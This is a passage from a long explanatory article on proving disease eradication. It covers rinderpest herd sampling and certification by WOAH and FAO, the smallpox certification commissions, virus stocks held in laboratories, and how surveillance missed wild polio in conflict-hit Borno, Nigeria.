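To reach an H of 0.95, the team has to test 59 animals. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, each animal has a 0.045 chance of giving a true positive, and the team has to test 66. Small herds need fewer tests. If a herd has 60 eligible animals and three of them have antibodies, testing 38 is enough, because the team is checking more than half of the herd.

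WOAH allowed teams to test fewer animals per herd if they visited enough extra herds to keep the overall probability at 95%. The table shows the trade-off for large herds and a perfect test.

| Animals tested per herd | H | Herds needed | Total blood samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.95 | 314 | 18,526 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 380 | 11,400 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 557 | 8,355 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5,990 | 5,990 |

Spreading the samples over more herds reduces the laboratory work because animals from the same herd give overlapping information. But it requires more journeys, and the IAEA noted that getting to the herd was often the main cost.

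IAEA's target was 4,500 samples a year from at least 300 herds, or about 15 per herd. In large herds at WOAH's design prevalence, such a survey has only about an 80% chance of detecting rinderpest. The chance rises to about 94% if 18% of the animals in an infected herd have antibodies, which is plausible for such a contagious virus. IAEA aimed to detect rinderpest at 1% prevalence with 95% confidence, but whether 4,500 samples were enough depends on the share of animals with antibodies in an infected herd, which it did not specify.

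Even a survey that met WOAH's standard could miss a small outbreak. In a stratum of 20,000 herds, 1% means 200 infected herds. If only five were infected, a random sample of 300 herds would have about a 7% chance of including any of them. Repeating the survey a year later would help if the virus had spread, but veterinary services also needed other ways to find small pockets of infection.

### Choosing herds without a list of herds

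WOAH required a separate sample for each stratum because livestock kept in different ways face different risks. If a tenth of a country's herds are nomadic, a national sample of 300 herds will include about 30 nomadic ones. If 1% of nomadic herds are infected and no other herds are, the survey has at most about a 26% chance of finding the infection. Sampling 300 nomadic herds raises this to 95%.

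Nomads were also the hardest people for veterinary services to reach. Venturi and Ostanello (2026), in *Rinderpest eradication and the resilience of African pastoralism*, point out that moving with their animals helps herders survive drought but exposes the animals to infection and makes regular veterinary care difficult. Where herds mixed, there might be no separate herds to sample, so WOAH let surveyors treat all the cattle in a village, or all those using a particular well or borehole, as one unit.

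Surveyors who had a complete list of herds (a sampling frame) could pick herds using random numbers. Otherwise, they could pick random points on a map and go to the herd nearest each point, if herds were evenly distributed. When herds are unevenly distributed, this method is more likely to select an isolated herd than one with close neighbours, because the isolated herd is the nearest one to a larger area. In that case, WOAH told surveyors to sample within a fixed distance of each point.

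Somalia had no functioning central government after 1991, and about 60% of its people depended on mobile livestock keeping. *The dynamics of rinderpest in nomadic pastoral systems* (Tempia, 2006) describes a survey of ten Somali regions that used random map coordinates. The designers planned 600 sites, with more in regions that had many cattle according to a livestock census published in 1989. They also generated spare points because they expected some places to have no cattle. Twenty teams used GPS receivers to reach the points, then looked for the closest herd within 10 kilometres. At each site they aimed to take blood from at least 15 cattle between one and three years old.

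The teams collected 9,216 samples from 562 sites. The survey's designers already suspected that rinderpest was present, so they wanted to estimate how common antibodies were in each region rather than test for freedom from rinderpest, and they did not use the formula for 300 herds. The survey still showed that teams could draw a roughly random sample from moving herds during a civil conflict. Surveyors later used random map coordinates in the Somali parts of Ethiopia and Kenya as well, treating the three countries as one stratum because their cattle crossed the borders.

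Even a random sample could miss infected herds if owners were able to refuse, because an owner who has seen sick animals may have more reason to refuse than one whose cattle are healthy. WOAH required participation to be compulsory for every selected herd. Veterinarians also had to examine all the animals in each selected herd for signs of disease, including those the wrong age for a blood test.

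### Searching where infection was most likely

A random survey is as likely to select a healthy herd in a quiet district as a herd beside a cattle market on a disputed border. Veterinary services could find small pockets of infection more efficiently by concentrating on higher-risk places, such as trade routes, areas with past outbreaks and districts that rarely sent reports.

Suppose a tenth of a country's herds are in border districts, where infection is five times as common as elsewhere. If 1% of all herds are infected, about 3.6% of the border herds are. With H equal to 1, surveyors need to visit only 83 border herds to have a 95% chance of finding rinderpest, compared with 299 herds chosen from the whole country. If the border is no riskier than anywhere else, those 83 visits give only a 57% chance. WOAH accepted evidence from such searches but acknowledged that it had not yet established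 how much random selection they should retain.

African buffalo offered another way to find hidden infection. The deaths in Kenya had shown that wildlife could reveal a strain that hardly affected cattle, so veterinarians could monitor such animals as sentinels for early signs of the disease. Antibodies in wild buffalo were also easier to interpret, because vaccination teams treated livestock. WOAH required blood surveys of wildlife in countries with a significant susceptible population.

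These surveys needed few animals. WOAH expected 99% of the eligible buffalo in a previously infected herd to have antibodies, so it considered five samples enough for a herd of 300. On that assumption, five samples would almost never miss a past infection. Even if only half of the buffalo had antibodies, all five samples would lack them only about 3% of the time. The tests were not fully validated for wildlife, so WOAH advised laboratories to combine two of them. Surveyors also had to consider age, since an old buffalo could have antibodies from an outbreak years earlier. In a herd with a known history, they could test only the animals born since the last infection.

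A more serious possibility was that the virus might persist in wild animals after it had gone from cattle. *Re-infection of wildlife populations with rinderpest virus* describes an investigation that found the virus or traces of it in three Kenyan national parks and analysed antibody results from 864 wild animals, about two-thirds of them buffalo. Recent infections had occurred only in the Somali ecosystem or at its edges. The investigators concluded that wildlife probably caught rinderpest from cattle occasionally and did not maintain it for long, but they considered this unproven.

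### Checking the surveillance system

Veterinary services also relied on farmers and district officers to report sick animals. The IAEA warned that field staff became less alert as outbreaks grew rarer, just when the remaining cases were hardest to find.

The smallpox programme had used chickenpox to check whether its searchers could find people with rashes. Rinderpest programmes made a similar check using stomatitis-enteritis, a combination of mouth sores and diarrhoea that several common cattle diseases can cause. All African countries had some of these diseases. If a district reported no cases of stomatitis-enteritis, its lack of rinderpest reports was little evidence that it had no rinderpest.

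IAEA set out eight performance indicators, which turned this idea into numbers that a chief veterinary officer could check. Several had deadlines:

- At least 80% of districts should send regular monthly disease reports on time.
- Headquarters counted the stomatitis-enteritis reports it received within 30 days of first contact, for every 100,000 susceptible animals.
- It also counted how many of these a veterinary professional had fully investigated within seven days of the report.
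- Laboratories had three days to give preliminary rinderpest results and 60 days to make a definite diagnosis.

Other indicators covered active searches and blood collection from livestock and wildlife. The IAEA wanted officers to review the results throughout the year, perhaps monthly, so they could call or visit a district before it had gone six months without reporting.

The indicators were hard to apply because a country needed to know how often stomatitis-enteritis normally occurred before it could judge whether it was finding enough cases. Most African countries lacked recent figures, so they had to set a target from whatever data they had, and a target that was too low would make poor surveillance look adequate.

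The IAEA also required investigators to obtain either a laboratory diagnosis of another disease or negative results from both virus tests and repeated antibody tests before dismissing a suspicious outbreak. If nobody had investigated an outbreak, or the results were inconclusive, it stayed in a category called "rinderpest compatible", so a veterinary service could not improve its record by leaving cases unexamined. A panel of experts was supposed to review this category periodically.

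### When a blood test was positive

A large blood survey would almost always produce some positive results, even in a country without rinderpest. If the test has a specificity of 0.995, about 22 of 4,500 samples from uninfected, unvaccinated cattle will test positive. Rejecting every country with a positive sample would have made freedom from rinderpest almost impossible to demonstrate. Surveyors therefore had to follow up each positive, and the sample-size formula assumes that they resolved every one correctly. Ausvet's *Simple 2-stage risk-based surveillance*, an online calculator for similar surveys, makes the same assumption.

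For rinderpest, investigators began the follow-up by checking whether the animal was young enough to have its mother's antibodies, old enough to have been vaccinated, or in fact a sheep or goat. They also had to consider peste des petits ruminants, a disease of sheep and goats caused by a related virus. Cattle that grazed with infected sheep or goats could catch this virus without becoming ill, and the resulting antibodies registered as rinderpest antibodies on some tests.

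Investigators then returned to the herd and its neighbours, took more blood and swabs, and tested for both antibodies and the virus. They also tried to trace where an infection could have come from. This second visit was important because errors in age were so common that a real infection could easily be dismissed as one.

The pattern of positives could also help distinguish infection from test error, because random errors should be scattered across a survey, while a contagious virus leaves clusters of positive animals. Forgotten vaccinations can also produce clusters, so a cluster was a reason to investigate, not proof of infection. In Somalia, Tempia found two clusters of antibodies and interpreted them as places where rinderpest might be persisting.

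Later surveys returned to the areas at highest risk. *Risk mapping of Rinderpest sero-prevalence in Central and Southern Somalia* reports that they still found antibodies there, but in a declining share of animals. Surveys in neighbouring parts of Kenya and Ethiopia found very few antibodies or none. Since an infected animal keeps its antibodies for life, older cattle could have kept testing positive long after the virus had disappeared. Veterinarians would expect a decline among young cattle if each new generation was exposed to less of the virus, and eventually to none.

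## Who certified that smallpox and rinderpest were gone

When Brazil recorded the last known case of smallpox in the Americas in April 1971, WHO had to decide who would judge whether the disease was really gone. Governments would stop vaccinating people and asking travellers for vaccination certificates only if they believed in the eradication. Until then, they would keep paying for both, and a few people would keep dying from complications of the vaccine.

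Many people had doubted throughout the campaign that smallpox could be eradicated, and WHO's smallpox unit was badly placed to reassure them. *The Certification of Eradication* concedes that other scientists would have been justified in questioning the unit's objectivity, because people who run a programme have a stake in its success. National health ministries had the same conflict of interest.

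WHO already had a procedure for malaria, in which teams of its own staff, consultants and expert advisers visited areas reported to be free of the disease. That work had shown that outsiders could not establish absence by themselves. They had to rely on the country's own records and check their quality in the field. The smallpox unit kept this division of labour but wanted assessors who worked for neither the country nor WHO. Each country would write a report on how it had eliminated smallpox and how it would have found any remaining cases. An international commission would then visit and decide whether to believe the report.

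### The first two commissions

The commission for South America met in August 1973 and did its job badly. Its chairman, Alfredo Bica, was Brazil's Secretary of Public Health, and the Brazilian government had insisted on his appointment. Several members, including Bica, had been involved in the eradication programme they were assessing. The smallpox unit gave them no detailed plan, and they reviewed the records superficially. Smallpox was gone from South America, but their work did little to show it. They then advised the whole continent to keep vaccinating as before, which gave up the main benefit of certification.

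WHO made the next commission, which visited Indonesia in April 1974, much harder to convince. It asked the governments of Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, since a hidden outbreak in Indonesia would threaten its neighbours first. One nominee had recently heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought smallpox was almost certainly present in the slums of Jakarta. The smallpox unit welcomed their doubts, because sceptics who changed their minds would be more convincing to others.

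The new chairman, Paul Wehrle, was an American professor of paediatrics with long experience of smallpox. He had visited Indonesia beforehand to find weaknesses in its surveillance and to plan, with the government and WHO's advisers, what evidence to collect. Health workers then searched high-risk areas again, and tens of thousands of village chiefs signed declarations that they had looked for smallpox and found none. The visit gave Indonesia time to fix problems before the commission arrived, but it also meant that Wehrle was judging evidence he had helped to plan. WHO repeated such visits in other countries.

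After much debate, WHO gave a seat on the commission to a senior Indonesian health official, Julie Sulianti Saroso. She opened the first session by inviting the members to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". Her government let them do so, which set a precedent for later commissions.

WHO allowed the members only two verdicts. They could say that they were satisfied that smallpox was gone, or that they would be satisfied if the country took specific measures. A member with doubts therefore had to name the missing evidence, and the country learned what it still had to do. But the rule assumed that some set of measures could always settle the question, and a member who suspected officials of hiding cases might not have been able to name one.

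### What a commission could judge in three weeks

Every later commission chose between the same two verdicts. None had a chairman from a country under review, and WHO usually kept that country's officials off the commission. It made an exception in India, where a senior military doctor joined so that the commission could visit areas closed to foreigners.

The eminent experts WHO wanted could spare only three or four weeks. The commission for India had 20 days in a country with more than 660,000 villages, so it could not check for smallpox directly. Its members instead asked whether India's health services would have found smallpox if it had been spreading during the previous two years. They were judging the surveillance system's sensitivity, though they did not quantify it.

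A commission usually spent two or three days in the capital studying the country report, then split into teams of one or two people who travelled for one to three weeks. They concentrated on places with poor records or an unusual risk of smallpox. Each day the members themselves chose which villages and health units to visit, so officials had less chance to prepare for the visits. They interviewed health workers, examined local records and often carried out small surveys, like the one that exposed Burma's faulty search for pockmarks.

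Some of the most useful work came before the commission's formal visit to Ethiopia. After two experts made a preliminary trip, the government and WHO agreed to replace a series of incomplete searches with one thorough search. When the full commission arrived in October 1979, it could concentrate on critical areas in the Ogaden desert, which its members reached by plane and helicopter.

Altogether, 76 experts from 48 countries served on these commissions. WHO chose members from many countries so that people there would learn from a colleague how much work had gone into the search.

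### Matching the scrutiny to the risk

In October 1977, the month of the last natural case of smallpox, WHO brought 17 experts to Geneva to advise on what evidence the rest of the world should supply. Early in 1978 it appointed most of them to a Global Commission, chaired by the Australian virologist Frank Fenner. The experts had sorted countries into three categories, and the Commission added a fourth.

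| Category | Countries | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallpox was endemic in 1967 or later | Visit by an international commission |
| 2 | Smallpox was not endemic in 1967, but surveillance was poor or the disease had recently been endemic nearby | Visit by selected experts |
| 3 | The Global Commission lacked detailed information | Detailed country report |
| 4 | All others | Signed government statement that there had been no smallpox for two years |

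WHO judged that 79 countries needed more than a signed statement to show they were free of smallpox. International commissions certified 63 of them, and the Global Commission assessed the other 16 from expert visits or detailed reports. Another 121 countries and territories sent statements. These were weak evidence, but hardly anyone suspected smallpox in countries such as Iceland.

Politics also affected the choice of procedure. South Africa, Namibia and Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) belonged in the first category, but organising a commission there would have been slow and difficult, so WHO used the second category's procedure instead. The Global Commission could still insist on better evidence, and in December 1978 it postponed its decisions on South Africa, China, Iraq, Madagascar and Democratic Kampuchea (now Cambodia).

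The Global Commission was not entirely independent of the programme. Isao Arita, who ran WHO's smallpox unit, served as its secretary, and D. A. Henderson, who had directed the campaign until 1977, was a member. The unit's staff, who had a stake in the result, also wrote the first draft of the final report. Twelve members revised the draft in October 1979, and the full commission, which could reject it, debated it for four days in December.

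### The Chinese outbreaks

China had a quarter of the world's population, and WHO knew almost nothing about how it had eliminated smallpox. Henderson and Arita asked travellers to China to look for pockmarked faces. They received about 15 reports, all about adults. In 1975, a survey of 2,350 Tibetan refugees in Nepal found 43 with pockmarks, none younger than 14. This suggested that smallpox had disappeared from Tibet in the early 1960s, but it revealed little about the rest of China.

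The Chinese government considered the matter closed. It declined to nominate a member of the Global Commission, and in April 1978 it refused to let a team visit. WHO spent the next year explaining through informal contacts that it did not doubt China's word but needed documents to convince others. In July 1979, Fenner and Joel Breman of the smallpox unit spent about two weeks in Beijing, Shanghai and Yunnan, the southern province where China's last known endemic cases had occurred in 1961. They could not go to Tibet, so Chinese officials surveyed it.

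In Yunnan's border counties, Chinese surveyors found no pockmarks on anyone under 20. Fenner and Breman were also impressed by the detailed local records and concluded that China's surveillance would have detected any later outbreaks. The Global Commission certified China free of smallpox on 9 December 1979.

In 1984 WHO learned that smallpox had continued in northern China until 1965. *The Completion of Global Certification* lists 318 cases in Inner Mongolia and neighbouring Shanxi province from 1962 to 1965. The cases resulted from variolation, an old method of immunizing people by deliberately infecting them with material from smallpox patients. Vaccine had been scarce, so parents turned to traditional healers to protect their children. Some healers had kept the virus for years in sealed jars of honey, and inoculated their own children every year to keep it alive.

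The certification of China was still correct, since it came 14 years after the last of these cases. Fenner and Breman were also largely right about the surveillance, because Chinese health workers had found the outbreaks. Zhao Kai, a scientist who had investigated them and recovered the virus, later helped write the country report that WHO's team reviewed in 1979. The Global Commission had good reason to think that Chinese officials would detect smallpox, but it could not ensure that they told WHO everything they had found. The surveys in Yunnan and Tibet could not make up for this, because the outbreaks had occurred elsewhere.

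### How governments responded

Governments believed the verdict. At the end of 1979, 103 countries were still routinely vaccinating against smallpox. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the WHO history, the number fell to 52 by the end of 1980, the year the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, and to seven a year later. The last two, Albania and France, stopped in 1984. Some armed forces kept vaccinating for political reasons that WHO could do little about.

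WHO expected some doubt to remain after the declaration, so it kept its rumour register open. It recorded 131 reports of suspected smallpox from 1980 to 1986. All were false alarms, including 54 cases of chickenpox and 42 errors by the news media. In 1984, for instance, *Newsweek* listed smallpox among the diseases in the Ethiopian famine, but the cases were measles. WHO also kept a reserve of vaccine, enough for about 300 million people by the end of 1985, in case the Global Commission was wrong or the virus escaped from a laboratory.

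### A dossier and a vote for rinderpest

Certification of rinderpest eradication relied more on documents. The *Joint FAO/OIE Committee on Global Rinderpest Eradication Final Report* (2011) describes how the process developed. In 2000, members of WOAH (then the OIE) adopted a first list of 86 countries they accepted as free of rinderpest on historical grounds. In 2008, WOAH reopened the list to countries in regions that had never had rinderpest or had eliminated it decades earlier, such as most of the Americas and western Europe.

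Every other country had to submit a dossier of evidence, including the results of its surveillance. At first, WOAH's Scientific Commission reviewed the dossiers on its own. From 2004 it sent them to an ad hoc group of rinderpest experts, who evaluated the evidence and made a recommendation. The Scientific Commission considered this advice and put its own proposal to the World Assembly, where delegates from the member countries voted on it. A country that gained free status had to reconfirm each year that it had no rinderpest.

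In January 2011 the ad hoc group evaluated the remaining countries. By then WOAH had reviewed all 198 countries and territories with susceptible animals, including some that were not members.

FAO and WOAH also wanted an independent review of the global claim and took WHO's Global Commission as their model. In 2009 they set up a joint committee with three members nominated by each organisation and an independent chairman. An earlier plan for a standing body to review countries' progress every year would have duplicated the Scientific Commission's work. The joint committee instead looked for gaps in the existing evidence. It met four times, consulted disease reports going back to 1924 and supported the ad hoc group's conclusions.

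As with smallpox, the review was only partly independent. FAO's *Declaration of Global Freedom from Rinderpest* (2013) lists William Taylor as a member of both the joint committee and the secretariat of FAO's eradication programme. Staff from FAO and WOAH also ran the committee's secretariat.

The committee concluded that rinderpest "as a freely circulating viral disease" was gone. WOAH's members adopted a declaration to that effect in May 2011, and on 2 July FAO's members adopted a resolution that the world was free from rinderpest "in its natural setting". Both phrases excluded virus held in laboratories.

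### Visits compared with dossiers

A country had a better chance of hiding a weakness from an expert reading a dossier in Paris than from a smallpox commission, which could drive to a district that officials had not expected it to choose and question the people there.

WOAH's reviewers had a more precise standard to apply than the smallpox commissions did. A country that had used random blood surveys could state how many herds it had sampled, and reviewers could calculate how likely the survey was to detect infection at the design prevalence. Smallpox commissions had to form an impression of a whole health service in a few weeks. Two careful commissions might have disagreed about the same country, with no calculation to settle the argument. But a calculation is only as reliable as the sampling and laboratory work behind it, which are easier to check in person.

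Different people also made the final decisions for the two diseases. Independent experts judged whether smallpox was gone from each country they visited, and the World Health Assembly then voted on the global declaration. For rinderpest, governments voted on each country's status through their delegates to WOAH. These delegates are mainly chief veterinary officers, so many of them were judging applications much like their own. They had some reason to be lenient with one another, but also a reason to be strict, because infected cattle could carry the virus across a border.

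Annual confirmation was better than a single verdict because it required countries to keep paying attention to rinderpest after they had gained free status. Members dropped this requirement once the whole world was free. Under *Infection with rinderpest virus*, a chapter of WOAH's animal health code, if a designated reference laboratory confirmed a single new case, WOAH would treat the entire country as infected and suspend the world's free status.

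To restore that status, several things would have to happen within six months:

- The affected country would have to eliminate the virus, slaughter all infected herds and vaccinated animals, and regain its own free status after a visit by international experts.
- Investigators would have to show that the virus had spread very little and was unlikely to return.
- They would also have to find its source and show that it had not come from an undetected reservoir.

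The last condition distinguishes a laboratory escape from a hidden reservoir. An escape would be an emergency, but only a reservoir would show that the 2011 declaration had been wrong. The slaughter rule may be harder to meet. At workshops before the declaration, chief veterinary officers warned that killing cattle was socially unacceptable or too expensive in many countries, so an outbreak there would inevitably end the world's rinderpest-free status.

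Eradication has also made a new rinderpest outbreak harder to recognise. The *Global Rinderpest Action Plan* (Myers, Metwally and colleagues, 2018) notes that no farmer or veterinarian had seen the disease in the field for more than 16 years. Eradication had also led to restrictions on diagnostic materials and vaccines that contain live virus, so a country facing an outbreak might struggle to get them quickly.

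### Virus left in laboratories

Some experts wanted the definition of smallpox eradication to include the destruction of all remaining virus. WHO instead defined eradication as the end of transmission, because it could check whether people were still infecting one another, but nobody could check every laboratory freezer in the world.

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case. She worked above a laboratory that was experimenting with the virus. She died in September. Her mother caught a mild case from her and recovered. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, had served on WHO's commissions for Afghanistan and Pakistan in 1976.

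The Global Commission treated the outbreak like an imported case that a country had contained, so the two-year waiting period did not restart. It certified the world free of smallpox 15 months after Parker's death. This fit the definition because her infection did not come from a hidden chain of natural cases. But the outbreak had shown that people could still catch smallpox after natural transmission ended.

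WHO could ask laboratories to destroy their smallpox virus or hand it over, but it could not compel them. Its requests had some success, and the number of laboratories holding the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to seven in December 1979 and four at the end of 1981. South Africa kept its stock until December 1983 because its health authorities feared that political isolation would leave them unable to diagnose a suspected case. They agreed to destroy it after a British virologist gave them cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which could not cause infection. Since 1984, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia have officially held the virus.

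These counts include only the stocks that laboratories knew about and were willing to report. In July 2014, scientists clearing out a storeroom on the US National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Tests showed two still contained live virus. The vials had gone unnoticed through WHO's inventory and three decades in which the United States officially kept all its smallpox virus in Atlanta.

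Rinderpest virus was more widely scattered. A 2011 survey found material containing it, including vaccine, in 44 laboratories in 35 countries. FAO and WOAH asked countries to destroy this material or move it to a few secure laboratories that the two organisations had inspected and approved. WOAH reports that, at the latest count, 12 institutions still have the virus, and only eight of them are approved. In 2025 WOAH's members recommended destroying all non-essential material, which WOAH (2026) says includes strains collected from infected animals.

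Destroying every sample would not remove all risk. The joint committee encouraged laboratories to fully sequence the genomes of old strains, since this reduces the need to keep live virus. Because someone might use a sequence to rebuild the virus, the committee also recommended banning this unless FAO and WOAH approve and the work is done in an authorised secure laboratory.

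## Polio in Nigeria and the infection that surveillance missed

Nobody has found a hidden reservoir of smallpox or rinderpest since the eradication declarations, but undetected polio did turn up in Nigeria. WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015. Less than a year later, health workers discovered that wild poliovirus had been spreading in the north-east for years.

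Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through faeces. It permanently paralyses a small share of the people it infects. Health services look for the virus by investigating children under 15 whose limbs suddenly become weak, a condition called acute flaccid paralysis. Other illnesses cause most of these cases, so a laboratory has to test each child's stool. In some places, laboratories also test sewage.

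### Removal from the endemic list

Nigeria reported 122 cases of type 1 wild polio in 2012, 53 in 2013 and six in 2014, according to CDC's 2015 report *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. The last of these patients became paralysed on 24 July 2014. By then, Nigeria was no longer detecting wild types 2 and 3.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *WHO Removes Nigeria from Polio Endemic List* (2015) announced that Nigeria had interrupted transmission, after 12 months without a case. This was not formal certification. *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3* (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014) explains that certification requires at least three years without wild virus, a year more than for smallpox, and sensitive surveillance throughout. Independent commissions review the evidence and certify a whole WHO region at once. Removing Nigeria from the list still implied that the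 virus was absent, and it was a false clearance because WHO and its partners believed this when it was untrue.

On 10 August 2016 Nigeria reported two new polio cases in Borno, a north-eastern state. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa et al., 2017) describes these and two more detected in September. All four patients were about two years old. Two had never received polio vaccine, and the others had received only some of their doses.

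Genetic sequencing ruled out a recent arrival from abroad. Poliovirus mutates as it spreads, so the differences between two samples show roughly how long ago they shared an ancestor. Nnadi and colleagues found that the closest known relative of the new viruses had last appeared in Borno in 2013. WHO's *Government of Nigeria reports 2 wild polio cases, first since July 2014* (2016) gives 2011 instead. Either way, the virus had gone undetected for about three years or more. The four samples were only distantly related to one another, so surveillance had probably missed more than one chain of infection.

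Earlier sequencing had seemed encouraging, because the number of genetic clusters of wild poliovirus that laboratories found in Nigeria fell from eight in 2012 to four in 2013 and two in 2014. The Borno lineage was still spreading in 2014, but it was not one of the two clusters found that year.

### Infections without paralysis

Smallpox made almost every infected person visibly ill, but type 1 poliovirus paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects who have no immunity. The probability that 200 infections paralyse nobody is 0.995 to the power of 200, or 37%, using the same arithmetic as for unreported smallpox cases. For 600 infections, the probability is about 5%. Even a polio programme that found every paralysed child would learn of only about 0.5% of infections, whereas the authorities in the Nigerian town of Ilorin had heard about roughly 3% of smallpox cases.

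Most programmes miss some paralysed children too. If a programme finds half of them, each infection has only a one in 400 chance of being detected. The table shows roughly how many infections there must be for a 95% chance of at least one reported case.

| Wild poliovirus | Infections per paralytic case | If every case is reported | If half are reported | If a tenth are reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
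| Type 1 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Type 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Type 2 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |

Vaccination makes poliovirus harder to detect. In *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2015) point out that people who have been vaccinated or infected before are safe from paralysis but can still catch the virus and pass it on. In a partly vaccinated population, fewer than one in 200 infections therefore causes paralysis. The virus can spread unnoticed for longest where vaccination has almost stopped it, much as mild rinderpest persisted in partly vaccinated cattle.

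Sewage tests can detect infections that cause no symptoms, but only among people whose waste reaches a sampling site. In Nigeria between 2014 and 2016, the sites covered about 3% of a district's population in an average month.

The poliovirus in Borno had almost certainly paralysed children whom nobody reported, because a virus that spreads for three to five years will normally infect far more than 600 people. Silent infection alone therefore does not explain why surveillance missed it.

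### Communities that nobody could reach

Boko Haram, a jihadist group, began seizing villages in Borno in 2012. At the height of the insurgency in 2015, vaccination and surveillance teams could not enter 60% of the state's settlements, according to CDC's 2018 report *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. The conflict wrecked nearly two-thirds of Borno's health facilities. It also cut off mobile phone networks, so people in these inaccessible areas had little chance of reporting a paralysed child.

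The polio programme knew about these areas but underestimated how many people lived there. Forbi, Musa and colleagues (2023), in *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas (LGAs) of Borno*, report that many programme staff thought the remaining population was too small and dispersed to sustain the virus. Satellite images later suggested that about 469,000 children under five were living in inaccessible parts of Borno in late 2016.

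Meanwhile, Nigeria's national indicators looked excellent. Polio programmes check their surveillance by counting cases of acute flaccid paralysis that are not polio, much as the smallpox programme counted chickenpox. The target is at least two such cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) found that only a handful of Nigeria's 774 districts missed this target in at least half of the months before July 2016. Most districts reported at least ten times the target rate.

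A district can meet its surveillance target even if nobody visits some of its villages. Suppose it has 100,000 children, of whom 40,000 live in villages held by insurgents. If health workers find ten cases of paralysis among the other 60,000, the district reports ten per 100,000, or five times the target. That figure would be the same whether those villages had no paralysed children or 20.

This matters most when the infection is likely to be in the places that surveillance cannot reach. Let q be the probability that any remaining infection is confined to unreachable communities, and let S be the sensitivity of surveillance everywhere else. The sensitivity of the whole system is then

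$$S_{\text{total}}=(1-q)S$$

With S = 0.99 and q = 0.02, the total sensitivity is 0.97. Starting from even odds, finding no cases would raise the probability of absence to about 97%. But if q is 0.9, the total sensitivity is 0.10, and finding no cases would raise the probability of absence from 50% to just 53%. Better surveillance in the reachable areas would barely help, because even S = 1 gives a total sensitivity of only 0.10.

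The virus was more likely to survive in the closed areas than almost anywhere else in Nigeria, because vaccinators could not enter them either. The value of q should therefore be higher than these areas' share of the national population. Surveillance can have a high average sensitivity and still miss infection in a community it cannot reach.

All four cases were detected in accessible parts of Borno, after children had left areas under insurgent control. Conflict only partly explains the surveillance failure, because reviewers also found inconsistent reporting of paralysis in some areas fully open to health workers.

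### How long to wait without a case

Simulations of polio in a population of 200,000 by Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *ERADICATION OF POLIOMYELITIS*, supported the three-year rule for certification. Such models simulate an epidemic many times, with who becomes infected or paralysed determined by chance. The modellers then count how often the virus was still spreading after a given period without a paralytic case, for example two years.

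Eichner and Dietz found that after two years without a case, the probability of continuing infection could still be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to fall to 5%, and after five years it was between 0.1% and 1%. They assumed that people mixed evenly and that every paralytic case was reported, but neither was true of Borno.

Other models gave shorter waits. For type 1 polio in north-west Nigeria, Kalkowska and colleagues estimated that 95% confidence would take one year with perfect surveillance and 1.25 years with the surveillance they thought the region had. But the virus survived in the north-east, where conditions were much worse.

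*Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* (Famulare, 2015) used data up to March 2015 to estimate an 84% probability that type 1 was gone. The model gave a probability of more than 99% that, if the virus was still there, a case would appear by the end of the year, and none did. The model allowed for imperfect surveillance by halving the assumed rate of paralysis across the whole country, so it did not represent communities where almost no cases are detected.

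After the Borno cases, modellers paid more attention to isolated groups. Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, simulated an unvaccinated population with no outside contact. In a group of a few thousand people, the virus usually dies out because it runs out of people to infect. In a group of several hundred thousand, it causes so many paralytic cases that even poor surveillance soon finds one. The virus was hardest to rule out in groups of about 20,000 to 30,000 people. If surveillance found only a tenth of the paralytic cases in such a group, it could take up to nine years without a detected case to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone. With perfect surveillance, the longest wait was about two and a half years.

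These figures are close to a worst case, since real communities are rarely completely isolated and seasonal changes in transmission make the virus more likely to die out. When the isolated group had regular contact with a well-monitored population, the virus spread to that population, where surveillance could detect cases. If a group is completely cut off and surveillance misses all of its cases, time without a reported case is no evidence that the virus has died out there.

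Kalkowska and Thompson (2021) modelled Borno and neighbouring Yobe, including two isolated groups in which surveillance found no cases. Under the conditions of 2014 to 2016, 95% confidence that the virus was gone required 2.42 years without a detected case. The two states had gone 2.18 years. In 19.5% of the simulations, the virus kept spreading at a low level and caused an outbreak in 2016. By this estimate the outbreak was not especially unlikely, although they knew about it when they built the model.

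Nightingale and colleagues instead estimated surveillance sensitivity month by month, as the chance of detecting the virus at a design prevalence of one infection per 100,000 children under 15 in at least one district. From 2014 to 2016, that chance was only 5 to 9% each month. At 7%, the chance of missing the virus for 23 months in a row is 0.93^23, or about 0.19. Starting from even odds that the virus was present, 23 months without a detection would therefore raise the probability of absence to about 84%.

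The full model, which also allows for reintroduction and differences between districts, gave an 85% probability that the virus was absent. The Borno cases do not refute the model, since it left a 15% chance that the virus was still present, but one outcome cannot do much to confirm it either. The result also depends heavily on the design prevalence. At one in 10,000, the model gave a high probability of absence by mid-2015, when the virus was certainly present. The model may also have overestimated the sensitivity of surveillance in Borno, because it relied on districts' reported paralysis rates, which stayed high despite the war.

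### Finding and reaching the closed villages

Nigeria and its neighbours responded to the 2016 cases with repeated vaccination campaigns, which reached more than 30 million children in northern Nigeria alone. Borno increased its sewage sampling sites from four to six. Maiduguri, the state capital, had already switched from monthly to weekly sampling in March, after a sewage sample contained a vaccine-derived virus. Such viruses descend from the weakened live virus in oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse if it spreads for long enough among poorly vaccinated people.

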